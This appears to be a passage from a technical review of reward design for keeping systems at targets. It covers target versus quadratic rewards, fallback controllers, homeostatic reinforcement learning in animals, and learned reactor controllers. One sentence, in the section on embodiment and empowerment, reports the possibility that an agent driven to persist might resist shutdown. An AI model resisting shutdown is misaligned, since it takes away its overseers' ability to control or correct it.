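The factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by the probability gives the same order as ranking them by the discounted sum of "at target" rewards. The objective is additive even if the designer never writes a reward function.

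For the pump and the tank, the probabilities are again 0.910 and 0.951, because a plant that is in its band at the drawn time has never tripped. When the coolant can leave the band and return, the objective gives much less information about the whole run. With γ = 0.99, a policy that keeps the coolant in its band for nine hours in every ten scores about 0.90, and so does a policy with a 0.9 chance of keeping it there for ever and a 0.1 chance of never getting it there.

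If the state is continuous, the chance of hitting the target exactly is usually zero. Researchers therefore either count any state within a small distance of the target as a success or use a probability density, which measures how concentrated the likely states are around the target. Contrastive methods such as CRL avoid calculating this density directly.

### Target rewards and quadratic costs

Lawrence and Mesbah ask why target rewards often work better than the quadratic penalties used in control engineering. A smooth version of the target reward is exp(−x²/2) at each step, where x is the deviation from the target in degrees. This reward is 1 at the target, 0.61 at a deviation of 1 degree and 0.0003 at 4 degrees. The corresponding quadratic reward, −x²/2, falls without limit as the deviation grows.

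Suppose one policy holds the coolant 1 degree from its setpoint for ever. Another lets it go 20 degrees off for one minute, perhaps to clear a blocked valve, and then holds the setpoint exactly. With γ = 0.99, the two rewards disagree:

| Policy | Quadratic return | Target return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree off for ever | −50 | 60.7 |
| 20 degrees off once, then exact | −200 | 99.0 |

Under the quadratic reward, the permanent small error scores higher than the detour because the detour's one bad minute dominates the sum. The target reward reverses this ranking because a minute far from the setpoint lowers the total by at most 1.

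Lawrence and Mesbah prove that, for any policy,

(1 − γ) × quadratic return ≤ log((1 − γ) × target return),

where both returns are expected values. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so each side is based on a weighted average over time. The left side averages the logarithms of the target rewards, while the right side takes the logarithm of their average, which can't be smaller. For the permanent 1-degree error, both sides equal −0.5. For the detour, the left side is −2 and the right side is −0.01.

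The bound guarantees a good target return when the quadratic cost is low, but it doesn't imply a bad return when that cost is high. It also doesn't show which objective a designer should want. The target reward is almost the same for an error of 20 degrees as for one of 200, although the larger error could destroy the plant. Lawrence and Mesbah also prove that, for a linear plant with random noise, the best policy under the target reward achieves a strictly higher target return than any linear-quadratic regulator. This shows that the objectives differ, but it doesn't show that the regulator controls the plant badly.

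The target reward also omits the penalty on effort. In the earlier plant with a constant disturbance, it would therefore remove the lasting error of 0.4 degrees but give the agent no reason to limit its use of the valves. Another drawback is that the reward is almost flat far from the target, so, as Lawrence and Mesbah point out, the agent has to plan far enough ahead to reach the region where the reward begins to rise.

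The first experiment used a double pendulum, two linked rods that a controller has to swing up and balance. The controllers were neural networks trained with an exact model of the pendulum, using each objective with two optimisation methods, Adam and SOAP. Only the target reward with SOAP balanced the pendulum consistently. The quadratic cost balanced it briefly with SOAP and failed with Adam.

Both the optimiser and the objective evidently mattered, but Lawrence and Mesbah show only one policy for each combination of the two. They trained the controllers on only the first 75 steps, and acknowledge that even the best one may not keep the pendulum up indefinitely. The experiment supports using the target reward to learn a difficult approach to the target, but it is weaker evidence that the reward produces lasting control.

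In the second experiment, an agent had to bring the concentration of a product in a simulated chemical reactor to 0.6 by adjusting the inflow and the cooling. The agent didn't know two properties of the reactions, and its measurements were noisy. It represented its uncertainty with up to 100 possible states and estimated the reward from how many of them were near the target.

With this kind of target reward, uncertainty about the concentration lowers the agent's expected reward. If the possible concentrations range from 0.4 to 0.8, few are close to the target of 0.6, even if their average is exactly 0.6. The agent can therefore increase its expected reward by acting in ways that reveal the reactor's properties. Engineers call this combination of control and experiment dual control.

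Lawrence and Mesbah trained agents with each reward in three versions of the problem, ranging from one with fixed properties and no uncertainty to one in which the properties varied between episodes. They tested all six agents on 1,000 episodes with random properties. Agents with target rewards did better when trained on the more realistic versions, while agents with quadratic rewards performed similarly whichever version they trained on. However, each agent's test score was the sum of a smooth reward for being near 0.6, which is close to what the target-reward agents had trained to maximise.

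### Learning with a fallback controller

Engineers often already have a controller that reaches the target, and want an agent to improve on it without losing that ability. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) combines a learning agent with a fallback controller of this kind, which could be a PID controller.

At each step, the agent tries to update its value estimate so that the current state is better, by at least a fixed amount, than the last state that passed this test. If the update succeeds, the learned policy chooses the next action. If the update fails, the fallback normally chooses it, but the learned policy may still do so with a probability that shrinks at every step.

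The value estimates are never above zero, so the agent can pass the test only a limited number of times. If its first estimate is −100 and each improvement must be at least 1, it can pass about 100 times. The exceptions also stop eventually, with probability 1. Once both have stopped, the fallback alone controls the plant, so the combined agent reaches the target with at least the probability that Osinenko and colleagues assume for the fallback.

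Osinenko and colleagues describe the problem as reaching a target region and not leaving it, but their main theorem guarantees only that the system comes arbitrarily close to the region again and again. Coolant that spent most of each day at 310 °C would meet this guarantee if it returned to its band every midnight. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts an environment as solved when the system reaches the goal set and stays there, while its goal-reaching property concerns whether a policy reliably gets there.

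Osinenko and colleagues obtain stronger results when the fallback is known to keep the distance to the target below a limit that shrinks to zero. Modified versions of their agent then also have bounds on overshoot and on how long the system takes to settle near the target. These guarantees come from the fallback. In a plant that runs for years without a reset, the fallback would keep the system near the target nearly all the time, and the learned policy would matter mainly at the start.

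The researchers tested the agent on six simulated systems, including pendulums, wheeled robots and a pair of connected water tanks, with quadratic rewards. It learned faster than six standard methods and finished with an equal or higher total reward. The standard methods also had help, since the researchers tried to pretrain each one to match the fallback's performance.

In a pole-balancing test, Osinenko and colleagues let the episode continue after the pole fell instead of ending it, so the agent had to recover. Soft actor-critic, a standard method, then needed about 80,000 steps to learn the task, compared with about 20,000 in the usual version. Their own agent needed considerably fewer than 20,000. They compared total reward rather than time at the target, so the results don't distinguish better holding from a faster or lower-penalty approach to the target.

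### How well non-experts specify goals and rewards

A goal-conditioned agent still needs someone to specify the right target. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared how well people without AI expertise could use goals and rewards. In the main study, 15 participants watched videos of a robot's behaviour and specified objectives that would produce it. Another 15 received an objective and chose which of three videos matched it.

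The tasks were to move a suitcase, stack blocks, and drive a passenger in a battery-powered car. Participants specified a goal by listing facts that should be true at the end, such as the suitcase's location. They specified a reward by assigning points to combinations of facts and actions, for example 50 points for ending the task while the robot held the suitcase.

Of the goals, 18 per cent were correct, compared with 47 per cent of the rewards. The figure for rewards includes 9 per cent that also allowed other behaviour, but rewards remain ahead without them. Many participants made their goals wrong by including facts that were true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot put the suitcase down before the end.

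The researchers then added animations that showed when each fact became false. With five new participants, 73 per cent of goals and 67 per cent of rewards were correct. In another version, 15 participants assigned points to facts alone, and 67 per cent of both goals and rewards were correct. The original advantage of rewards therefore probably came from how the study presented the task. Predictions of behaviour were 93 per cent accurate with goals and 91 per cent accurate with rewards.

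Participants still found goals easier to specify. They rated the workload of specifying goals at 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 12.7 for rewards, and took about 80 per cent longer to specify a reward than a goal. The groups were small, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the tasks were simple and had no randomness, and factors such as fatigue could have affected the results.

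None of the tasks involved maintaining a state. Every task had an action that ended it, and only the final state determined whether a goal was met. The car had to charge its battery, but only so that it could complete the trip. A participant could not have specified that the battery should stay above 20 per cent throughout, because listing this as a goal would have constrained only the charge at the end.

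## Homeostasis as a reward in models of animals

In these experiments, a person chose the target and the reward. Animals keep their temperature, water and salt within narrow limits without anyone choosing either for them. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe a "reward paradox". An agent playing a video game receives its score as a number through a dedicated channel, whereas an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to infer their value itself.

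Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but this doesn't explain how one animal learns during its life which actions help it do so. Evolution couldn't just attach a fixed reward to each sensation, because the value of food depends on how hungry the animal is. Food also stays in the body and changes what the animal needs next, whereas points in a game usually have no further effect on a learning agent.

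Juechems and Summerfield propose that animals represent setpoints for their internal states, and that reward is progress towards those setpoints. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, whose 1943 drive-reduction theory held that needs produce drives and that animals act to reduce those drives.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put Hull's idea into the terms of reinforcement learning. The animal's internal state H is a list of quantities, such as temperature, glucose and water, and H* lists their setpoints. The drive D(H) measures the distance between the two:

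D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where the sum is over the quantities, and n and m determine the shape of the drive. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and an animal is 3 units short of water but has no other need. Its drive is then the square of the shortage, or 9. The first unit of water lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 5. The second unit gives a reward of 3, and the third gives 1. A fourth unit would take the animal past its setpoint and give a reward of −1.

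If the animal is also 3 units short of food, the first unit of water earns a reward of only 2.9, because the drive depends on both shortages. The model also implies that animals are cautious about gambles. An animal that is 2 units short of water gets a reward of 3 from one certain unit, but an average reward of 2 from an even chance of two units or none.

Keramati and Gutkin chose the condition n > m > 1 to obtain these effects, which match several findings about animals. In one kind of experiment, a rat has to press a lever more times for each successive portion of food, and the researcher records when it gives up. Rats persist longer for larger portions and when they are hungrier. Other studies found that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The model explains the direction of these effects but not their sizes.

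### What discounting adds

Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps. The discounted return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁ has a weight of −1 in the first bracket and +γ in the second, which makes −(1 − γ) in total. D₂ has −γ and +γ², or −(1 − γ)γ. Collecting the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal's actions can't change D₀, so when γ is below 1, a policy that maximises the return also minimises the discounted sum of future drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, and the formula also holds for endless runs if the drive stays bounded.

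With γ = 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero, so the intermediate terms cancel. The total reward over T steps is therefore D₀ − D_T, the first drive minus the last. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk, where the total climb minus the total descent depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

For example, suppose an animal starts at its setpoint. Its drive rises to 8 at step 1, stays there through step 9 and falls to 0 at step 10. The animal receives a reward of −8 on the first step and +8 on the tenth. Without discounting, its return is 0, the same as if it had never left the setpoint. With γ = 0.9, the return is −8 + 8 × 0.9⁹, or about −4.9.

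A designer could instead reward being at the setpoint, by giving minus the drive after every step. The two rewards give the same excursion very different scores:

| Reward at each step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in drive | −4.9 | −0.69 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Minus the drive | −49.0 | −69.2 | −71.7 | −72 |

Rewarding improvement and rewarding being at the setpoint are therefore different objectives. If nothing else affects reward, they rank policies in the same order for any γ below 1, because the return for improvement is a constant plus 1 − γ times the return for being at the setpoint. The factor 1 − γ matters once effort also reduces reward. If the effort of preventing the excursion immediately reduces reward by 1 unit, an animal rewarded for improvement makes the effort at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. The more weight it gives the future, the less it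 will do to prevent a temporary deviation. An animal whose reward is minus the drive makes the effort at every γ in the table.

Average reward can't replace discounting when the reward is the fall in drive. As long as the drive stays bounded, that fall averages zero over an endless run under every policy, including one that leaves the animal permanently hungry.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, and suggest that this explains why animals discount. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the theory, repeats that the proof of optimality requires discounting. But this requirement comes from the choice of reward. An animal that received minus the drive as its reward over a single day would have a reason to stay near its setpoint even without discounting.

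The review also notes a link to reward shaping, which Berducci and colleagues used to add changes in a potential to a basic reward. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the changes in drive are the whole reward, so when they cancel, no reward remains to keep the animal at its setpoint.

One of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations complicates their conclusion. An agent started 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit up or down on each trial. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units away, and its distance was similarly bounded in a version without discounting. This result is compatible with their proof, which is about which policies are optimal rather than where a learning agent goes. But it suggests that a learning agent can stay near its setpoint even when its objective does not depend on the path it takes.

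### Bodies that drift and die

In the original model, the internal state changes only when the animal acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that such an agent has to reach its setpoint only once and can then do nothing forever. In effect, it has an achievement goal. They add that the model discounts reward by the number of actions, regardless of whether a minute or a day passes between two meals.

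Their version runs in continuous time, and the body uses up its resources even when the agent does nothing. The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. If J is the discounted integral of future drive, the return is

V = D + ln(γ) × J.

Since ln(γ) is negative, maximising V again means minimising J. The agent now has to keep acting to stay near its setpoint, as an operator does with coolant that loses heat.

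Laurencon and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that moved around a flat space with four resources at fixed places. Walking and running tired the agent, and it had to sleep. It started with no knowledge of its body or surroundings, and learned to predict how its state would change and how much drive it would accumulate from each position. After training, it predicted less future drive at positions near whichever resource it lacked. Laurencon and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept. They don't report how long the agent kept its needs within limits, so the simulation is better evidence that the agent had learned where to go than that it could maintain itself.

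Real animals can also die, but the agents in Keramati and Gutkin's simulation with one-unit steps could not. Their drive had no fatal point, and they could reverse every step. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals could learn as these agents did to avoid fatal extremes without experiencing them. However, among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units, so at least one agent would have died if a deviation of 50 had been fatal.

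Rewarding a fall in drive does not penalise death itself. If an animal dies at a drive of 8 and its rewards stop, its return is the same as if it had lived for ever at that drive, because a constant drive also gives zero reward. Using minus the drive as the reward would be worse, because it creates the incentive for suicide that Wyeth and Hutter discuss. With either reward, the designer has to add a separate penalty for death.

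*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) instead defines homeostasis as the ability of an agent's policy to keep the agent out of terminal states, such as death, from which it can never act again. Distance from a setpoint is then only a guide to danger, because a small deviation that the animal can't reverse may matter more than a large one that it can.

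Christov-Moore and colleagues propose that such an agent should maximise empowerment, the measure of control over the future that Ringstrom and Schrater use. This gives the agent a reason to avoid death and also situations that reduce its options. Their argument is conceptual, and they support it with other researchers' simulations. They acknowledge that an artificial agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down.

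The cited simulations also show that agents' behaviour depends on what the designer includes in the drive. In one, agents that could observe a partner's needs helped it only when their own drive included the partner's deviation from its setpoint. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studies this kind of coupling and uses the fall in drive, multiplied by a constant, as the reward.

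### Learning to act before a deviation

Some of the best evidence for combining homeostasis with learning comes from responses that begin before the body is disturbed. In 1980, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, they gave the cue without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

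Feedback from current temperature can't explain this warming response, because the temperature was still normal when the cue came. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could either start warming at the cue or do nothing. They scored each choice by the discounted reductions in drive that followed over the next 24 hours. Warming at the cue reduced the later deviation in temperature, so the agent learned to choose it, and it overheated when the cue came without ethanol.

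This explanation depends on discounting, because without it the score is 0 whether or not the agent prepares, as long as the temperature is back to normal by the end of the 24 hours. The simulated agent already had a warming response available, so the simulation explains why a rat would learn to use such a response but not how the body produces it.

Yoshida and colleagues point out that an agent of this kind may also accept a larger error now to reduce the total error later. Their example is fever, which moves body temperature away from its setpoint but helps the immune system return to normal.

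### Water by mouth and by tube

A simple drive-reduction theory predicts that water is equally rewarding however it enters the body. McFarland tested this in 1969 with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for a drink. He then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other.

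Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The first group pecked the yellow key more and more, then stopped as they became full. The second group never made a habit of pecking it, although the water would have reduced their thirst. In a further test, McFarland varied how much of the water came by each route. The animals stopped after the same total amount whatever the proportions.

Keramati and Gutkin explain the difference by separating the water's actual effect, which changes the internal state, from the effect the animal estimates by taste, which it uses to calculate its reward. Water delivered through the tube has no taste, so they set its estimated effect to zero. The model then reproduces both results, although the second group's lack of interest follows directly from that assumption.

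Later evidence suggests the assumption is too strong. Yoshida and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Grove and colleagues that separated the taste of fluids from their effects after absorption. Mice learned to prefer the fluids that rehydrated them better. An animal may therefore use taste to estimate a fluid's effect immediately, then correct the estimate after absorbing the fluid.

Taste can also make an animal keep its internal state at the wrong level. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for each portion of very tasty food. If the drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint and each portion raises the internal state by K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). With T = 4 and K = 1, the animal eats as if its setpoint were 2 units higher. In their simulation, agents settled at the setpoint when given ordinary food but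 above it when given tasty food.

### Salt and dopamine

Salt is the clearest example of a reward that can change sign. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats normally find a strong salt solution unpleasant but drink large amounts of it when they are low on sodium. A fixed reward for the taste of salt could not explain both responses. A setpoint could, because the same drink reduces drive in a depleted rat and increases it in a rat with enough sodium.

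Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, fitted the model to an experiment by Fortin and Roitman. Rats low on sodium could drink from two bottles for ten minutes. When one contained a sodium salt and the other a potassium salt, they drank about a tenth of their total from the potassium bottle. They liked lithium as much as sodium, probably because the same taste fibres respond to both.

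Duriez and colleagues' simulated rats chose every 15 seconds whether to drink and from which bottle. They lost a little sodium after each choice and received a small penalty for drinking. The researchers adjusted six quantities, including the setpoint and the learning rate, until the simulated rats drank about as much potassium as the real ones.

The researchers then compared the model's prediction errors (the differences between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expects) with recordings of dopamine in rats' brains. In both, the response to sodium was larger in sodium-depleted animals and shrank as they recovered. This comparison is more informative than the match in drinking, because the researchers had fitted six quantities to a single drinking score. The equal liking for lithium is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers gave the two salts the same estimated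 effect at the start.

None of these experiments shows whether animals receive reward for improvement or for being at the setpoint. With discounting, both rewards favour the same behaviour. An agent that values every state correctly would also have the same prediction errors under both, apart from a constant factor. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to study how animals learn or how they weigh deviations from the setpoint against effort.

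Keramati and Gutkin propose several further tests without reporting results, including one on the order of events. Suppose an animal with a drive of 4 will get one outcome that lowers the drive by 4 and another that raises it by 4. With γ = 0.9, taking the helpful outcome first earns 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, and taking it second earns −0.4. Without discounting, both orders earn 0. A preference for the helpful outcome first would count against an undiscounted reward for improvement, but it would also follow from an undiscounted penalty on the drive.

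Another test would be to suddenly cut the food per lever press from 1 gram to 0.125 grams. A feedback controller that acts whenever the internal state falls below the setpoint would switch directly to a faster steady rate of pressing. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the animal waits as long as usual, gets too little food, and then presses in a short burst until it has made up the shortfall.

### Where setpoints come from

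Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory from bodily needs to goals such as financial security or a career. They cite a study in which New York taxi drivers tended to stop work once they had earned a certain amount, even on days with plenty of customers. A daily earnings target is a setpoint for a total, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* treats setpoints of this kind as a separate kind of objective.

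In the main example of *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), an agent's task is to collect exactly three apples. Its count starts at −3, rises by 1 with each apple, and the agent is penalised by the distance between its final count and zero. Like the undiscounted fall in drive, this objective does not depend on the path the agent takes to its final count.

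Juechems and Summerfield also describe an experiment in which people ran virtual zoos. On each trial, they chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended about equally on the size of the offers and on which animal the zoo was short of. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals.

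The experiment is limited as evidence for setpoints because the payment rule rewarded balance, so a participant who only wanted money would also have corrected the imbalance. Neither animal had a target number, and more of both was always better. Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary, partly because the animals were ultimately worth money.

Defining reward by setpoints also raises the question of where the setpoints come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, it would be circular to say that an animal chooses its goals by their reward. For water and food, Juechems and Summerfield consider it safe to assume that the setpoints are innate, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determines both the setpoints and the shape of the drive. For ambitions such as becoming a lawyer, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people derive some goals from simpler needs and adopt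 others from friends or advertising, but they admit they don't know how people set them.

Some researchers doubt that the body needs setpoints. They see a stable body weight as a settling point, the level at which opposing influences happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can describe such a system with an energy function whose minimum is at the settling point, and treat that function as the drive. Like the earlier cost (u + 1.5x)², however, a drive constructed from the settling point only restates what it was constructed from. It becomes informative when it also predicts what the animal will learn to do after its surroundings change, as in the experiments with ethanol and salt.

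## What controllers of reactors and other plants are asked to optimise

Engineers who train a controller for a plant have to choose both the setpoints and the reward, whereas nobody had to specify an animal's setpoints. Most of the learned controllers below receive a reward at each step that measures an error, and they maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. Their designers add limits, a record of past error or a lower layer of conventional controllers to handle what the sum leaves out.

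| System | Reward at each step | Treatment of limits | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant following demand | Minus the squared gap between power demanded and supplied | Cap on the chance of breaking a temperature limit | Simulator |
| Boiling-water reactor | Minus a weighted sum of power error and control-rod speed | Penalty outside a wide range of power | Simulator |
| Reactor start-up | 10 for each of three quantities in its band, plus 0.1 | Penalty of 10, and the episode ends | Simulator |
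| Fusion plasma, current and shape | Score from 0 to 1, close to that of the worst-controlled quantity | Extra reward terms for avoiding undesirable states | Simulator, then real machine |
| Fusion plasma, height | Fall in the distance from the target height | Episode ends at 5 cm from the target | Simulator, then real machine |
| Cooling of buildings | Minus the energy used | Agent may not choose actions it predicts will break a limit | Real buildings |

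### A learned agent above conventional controllers

*Possibilities of reinforcement learning for nuclear power plants* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that engineers often design a PID controller for a single subsystem with one control variable. These controllers often overshoot or respond too slowly in more complex operations.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) keeps the PID controllers and adds a learned agent above them. The simulated plant is a 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. One PID controller regulates the reactor's power, and two others hold the temperatures at the core's inlet and outlet by adjusting pumps. The agent chooses the power setpoint so that the plant follows changes in demand.

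*Reinforcement Learning for Performance Optimization* (Dave, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a set of Argonne National Laboratory slides on Idaho National Laboratory's website, describes the same division of work. The agent receives the plant's state and sends its choices to PID and on/off controllers, which operate the equipment. Dave, Sun and colleagues chose this arrangement so that operators could override the agent and the lower controllers could enforce the equipment's physical limits.

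The plant needs the agent because it has more quantities to control than devices to control them. When the reactor reduces its power, the PID controllers return the core temperatures to their setpoints. But the temperatures in a second salt circuit, which carries heat from the core's circuit to the steam generator, settle at new values. Repeated temperature swings can make components fail, so Sun and colleagues set a lower limit at one point in this circuit and an upper limit at another. To keep the temperatures within these limits, the agent may have to supply more or less power than the grid requires.

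### Limits as constraints

If p is the power demanded and a is the power the agent chooses, the reward at each step is

r = −(p − a)².

With this reward alone, the agent's best policy would be to set a equal to p, so the task is difficult only because of the temperature limits.

The designer could subtract a fixed penalty for every step on which the plant breaks a limit, but the right size for the penalty depends on what the agent gains by breaking it. Suppose the plant can keep within a limit only by missing demand, which lowers the reward by 0.25 a step. The agent then gets more reward by breaking the limit if the penalty is 0.1, but not if it is 0.3. If demand falls further, so that keeping within the limit lowers the reward by 0.36 a step, a penalty of 0.3 is too small.

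Sun and colleagues therefore started from a different requirement, which is that the plant should stay within all its limits for a whole run with at least a given probability. A learning algorithm can't easily improve this probability directly, because its gradient is intractable. They replaced it with a stricter requirement on the number of steps spent outside each limit:

chance of ever breaking a limit ≤ expected number of steps on which it is broken.

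If the expected number of violating steps is at most δ for each of two limits, the chance of breaking either limit is at most 2δ. Capping the expected number can be much stricter than capping the chance of a violation. For example, if the plant breaks a limit in 1 per cent of runs and stays outside it for 50 steps each time, the chance of a violation is 0.01, but the expected number of violating steps is 0.5. Counting only the first violation, as the flag described earlier does, would remove this difference. Sun and colleagues also discount the violations and tighten the cap to compensate.

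The result is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises one expected sum while keeping others below fixed caps. Bowling and colleagues' example of a preference reversal involved this kind of problem.

### How multipliers bring back a weighted sum

To solve the constrained problem, Sun and colleagues give each limit a multiplier, λ₁ or λ₂. Let C₁ be 1 on any step when the plant breaks the first limit and 0 otherwise, and define C₂ in the same way for the second. The agent then trains on the reward

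r − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂.

Both multipliers start at 0, so at first the agent learns only to follow demand. If the policy breaks a limit more often than the cap allows, the training program slowly raises that limit's multiplier, which gives the agent time to adapt to each new penalty. As the agent learns to stay within the limits, the multipliers rise more slowly.

At any moment, the agent is therefore maximising an ordinary weighted sum of penalties for missed demand and violations. The constraint affects the agent only by changing those weights during training. Once training ends, the weights and the policy are both fixed, so no multiplier rises if the plant later faces a demand curve that makes the limits harder to respect than any in training.

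A weighted sum is also poorly suited to caps that allow a few violations. In the example where staying within the limit lowers the reward by 0.25 per step, an agent with a multiplier of 0.24 always breaks the limit and one with 0.26 never does. The agent is indifferent only at exactly 0.25, and it would then have to choose at random to break the limit as often as the cap allows.

The program never lowers a multiplier, because Sun and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from swinging between policies that stay within the limits and policies that break them. But violations early in training can push a multiplier higher than the final policy needs.

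### What the learned multipliers achieved

Sun and colleagues compared their method with agents that had a fixed multiplier throughout training. The score is the basic reward minus 1 for each violation, so higher is better:

| Multiplier | Time outside a limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.0% | −1,600 |
| 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |
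| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |

The learned multipliers did best, but a fixed multiplier of 0.4 was nearly as good, and the small difference could be due to imperfect training. With perfect training, an agent with a multiplier of 0.5 would not break the limits more than one with 0.4. In the test it did, by 0.16 percentage points, which is almost as large as the advantage of the learned multipliers over 0.4. The clearer benefit of learning the multipliers is that the designer doesn't have to search for a good value by hand.

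The figures also don't show whether the agent met the original requirement, which was about whole runs. The test had 30 runs of 2,250 steps, so 0.15 per cent of the time is about 100 steps. Those violations could all have occurred in one run or been spread across all 30.

All these results come from a simplified model of the plant. According to Dave and colleagues, the full simulator takes about 16 hours to compute 1,000 seconds of operation, which is too slow for training. When Sun and colleagues moved an agent from the simplified model to the full simulator, it followed demand well until a temperature neared its limit. The agent's power setpoint then began to oscillate and made other quantities unstable, even though the researchers had restricted how much the setpoint could change at each step.

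Sun and colleagues suspect that their simplified model, built from smooth changes in power, didn't capture how sharply a reactor can respond to sudden ones. The lower layer of controllers did not prevent the problem, because a PID controller that follows its setpoint well will also follow a bad one.

### Direct control of a boiling-water reactor

Chen and Ray (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of a Boiling Water Reactor*, trained an agent to choose the position of the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Its reward at each step is

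−10 × |power error| − 0.01 × |rod speed|,

with a further penalty if power falls to zero or reaches twice its normal level. The error is a fraction of normal power. Chen and Ray chose the two weights by trial and error.

Given the allowed range of rod positions, the fastest possible movement is penalised only as much as a power error of 0.004 per cent. The penalty applies to speed rather than position, so the agent can hold the rods still anywhere without penalty. Unlike the earlier cost function x² + u², this reward therefore gives the agent no reason to accept a lasting error in exchange for less effort.

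The agent's inputs include the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change in measured power, which correspond to the three terms of a PID controller. Chen and Ray point out that even a simple linear policy could use these inputs to act as a well-tuned PID controller.

The tests compared the agent with an H-infinity controller, a conventional design that limits the worst-case effect of disturbances. They varied a parameter μ that describes how strongly steam in the core affects the reaction. Without control, the model reactor is stable for μ up to 1, oscillates above that and may become chaotic above about 1.65.

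| Test, with μ from 0.8 to 2.0 | Learned agent settles in | H-infinity controller settles in |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint changes by 1 per cent | about 0.38 s | 0.41 to 9.7 s |
| Sudden disturbance to the reaction | about 0.16 s | 6.1 to 12.1 s |

The agent's advantage was largest where the reactor was hardest to control. However, the tests stayed within the range of μ it had trained on, 0.5 to 2.0. Chen and Ray also acknowledge that discounting removes the usual proof of stability, and their evidence that the agent keeps the reactor stable comes from simulated runs.

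### Three targets during start-up

Bae, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant*, studied the heating of a pressurised-water reactor before it produces power. Operators normally do this by hand, which usually takes more than eight hours. They have to control the coolant's pressure, volume and temperature together, and most of the valves affect more than one of the three.

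The team, from the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, trained a single agent on a simplified plant simulator. Once a minute, the agent chose positions for four valves and the power of a heater, and proportional controllers then moved the equipment to match. At each decision, the agent received a reward of 10 for each quantity within its band and 0.1 for continuing. The bands extended either side of the target by 1 kg/cm² for pressure, 2 percentage points for the coolant level and 3 °C for temperature.

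Bae and colleagues preferred these all-or-nothing rewards because penalties based on distance from the target require the designer to put pressure, volume and temperature on a common scale. The designer still makes a similar choice, though, by setting the widths of the bands and giving each target the same 10 points. A run that holds two targets for six hours earns about 7,200 points before discounting, and so does a run that holds all three for four hours and then breaks a limit, since the penalty for breaking a limit is only 10 points.

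Breaking a limit also ends the episode, and the lost future reward is usually the larger penalty. This loss is far greater for an agent that is doing well. An agent with all three targets in their bands and two hours left would lose about 3,600 points, while one with no targets in their bands and no prospect of reaching any would lose at most 12.

The agent learned to hold pressure and volume after about 400 episodes, but took about 4,200 to learn to hold temperature. Heating the coolant takes much longer, so the agent rarely reached the temperature band by chance. Earlier versions without relabelled goals never learned to hold temperature. The final agent dealt with pressure first, then volume, then temperature, which let it start earning the quicker rewards early.

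Even near the end of training, 24 of 195 episodes ended because the agent broke a limit. Some of these failures may have come from the random variation in actions that the training method uses for exploration. In a later demonstration without that variation, the agent also cooled the plant down, which it had not been trained to do. Real plants also have a protection system, separate from the controller, that shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a set threshold, as Bae and colleagues describe.

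### Fusion plasma and lasting error

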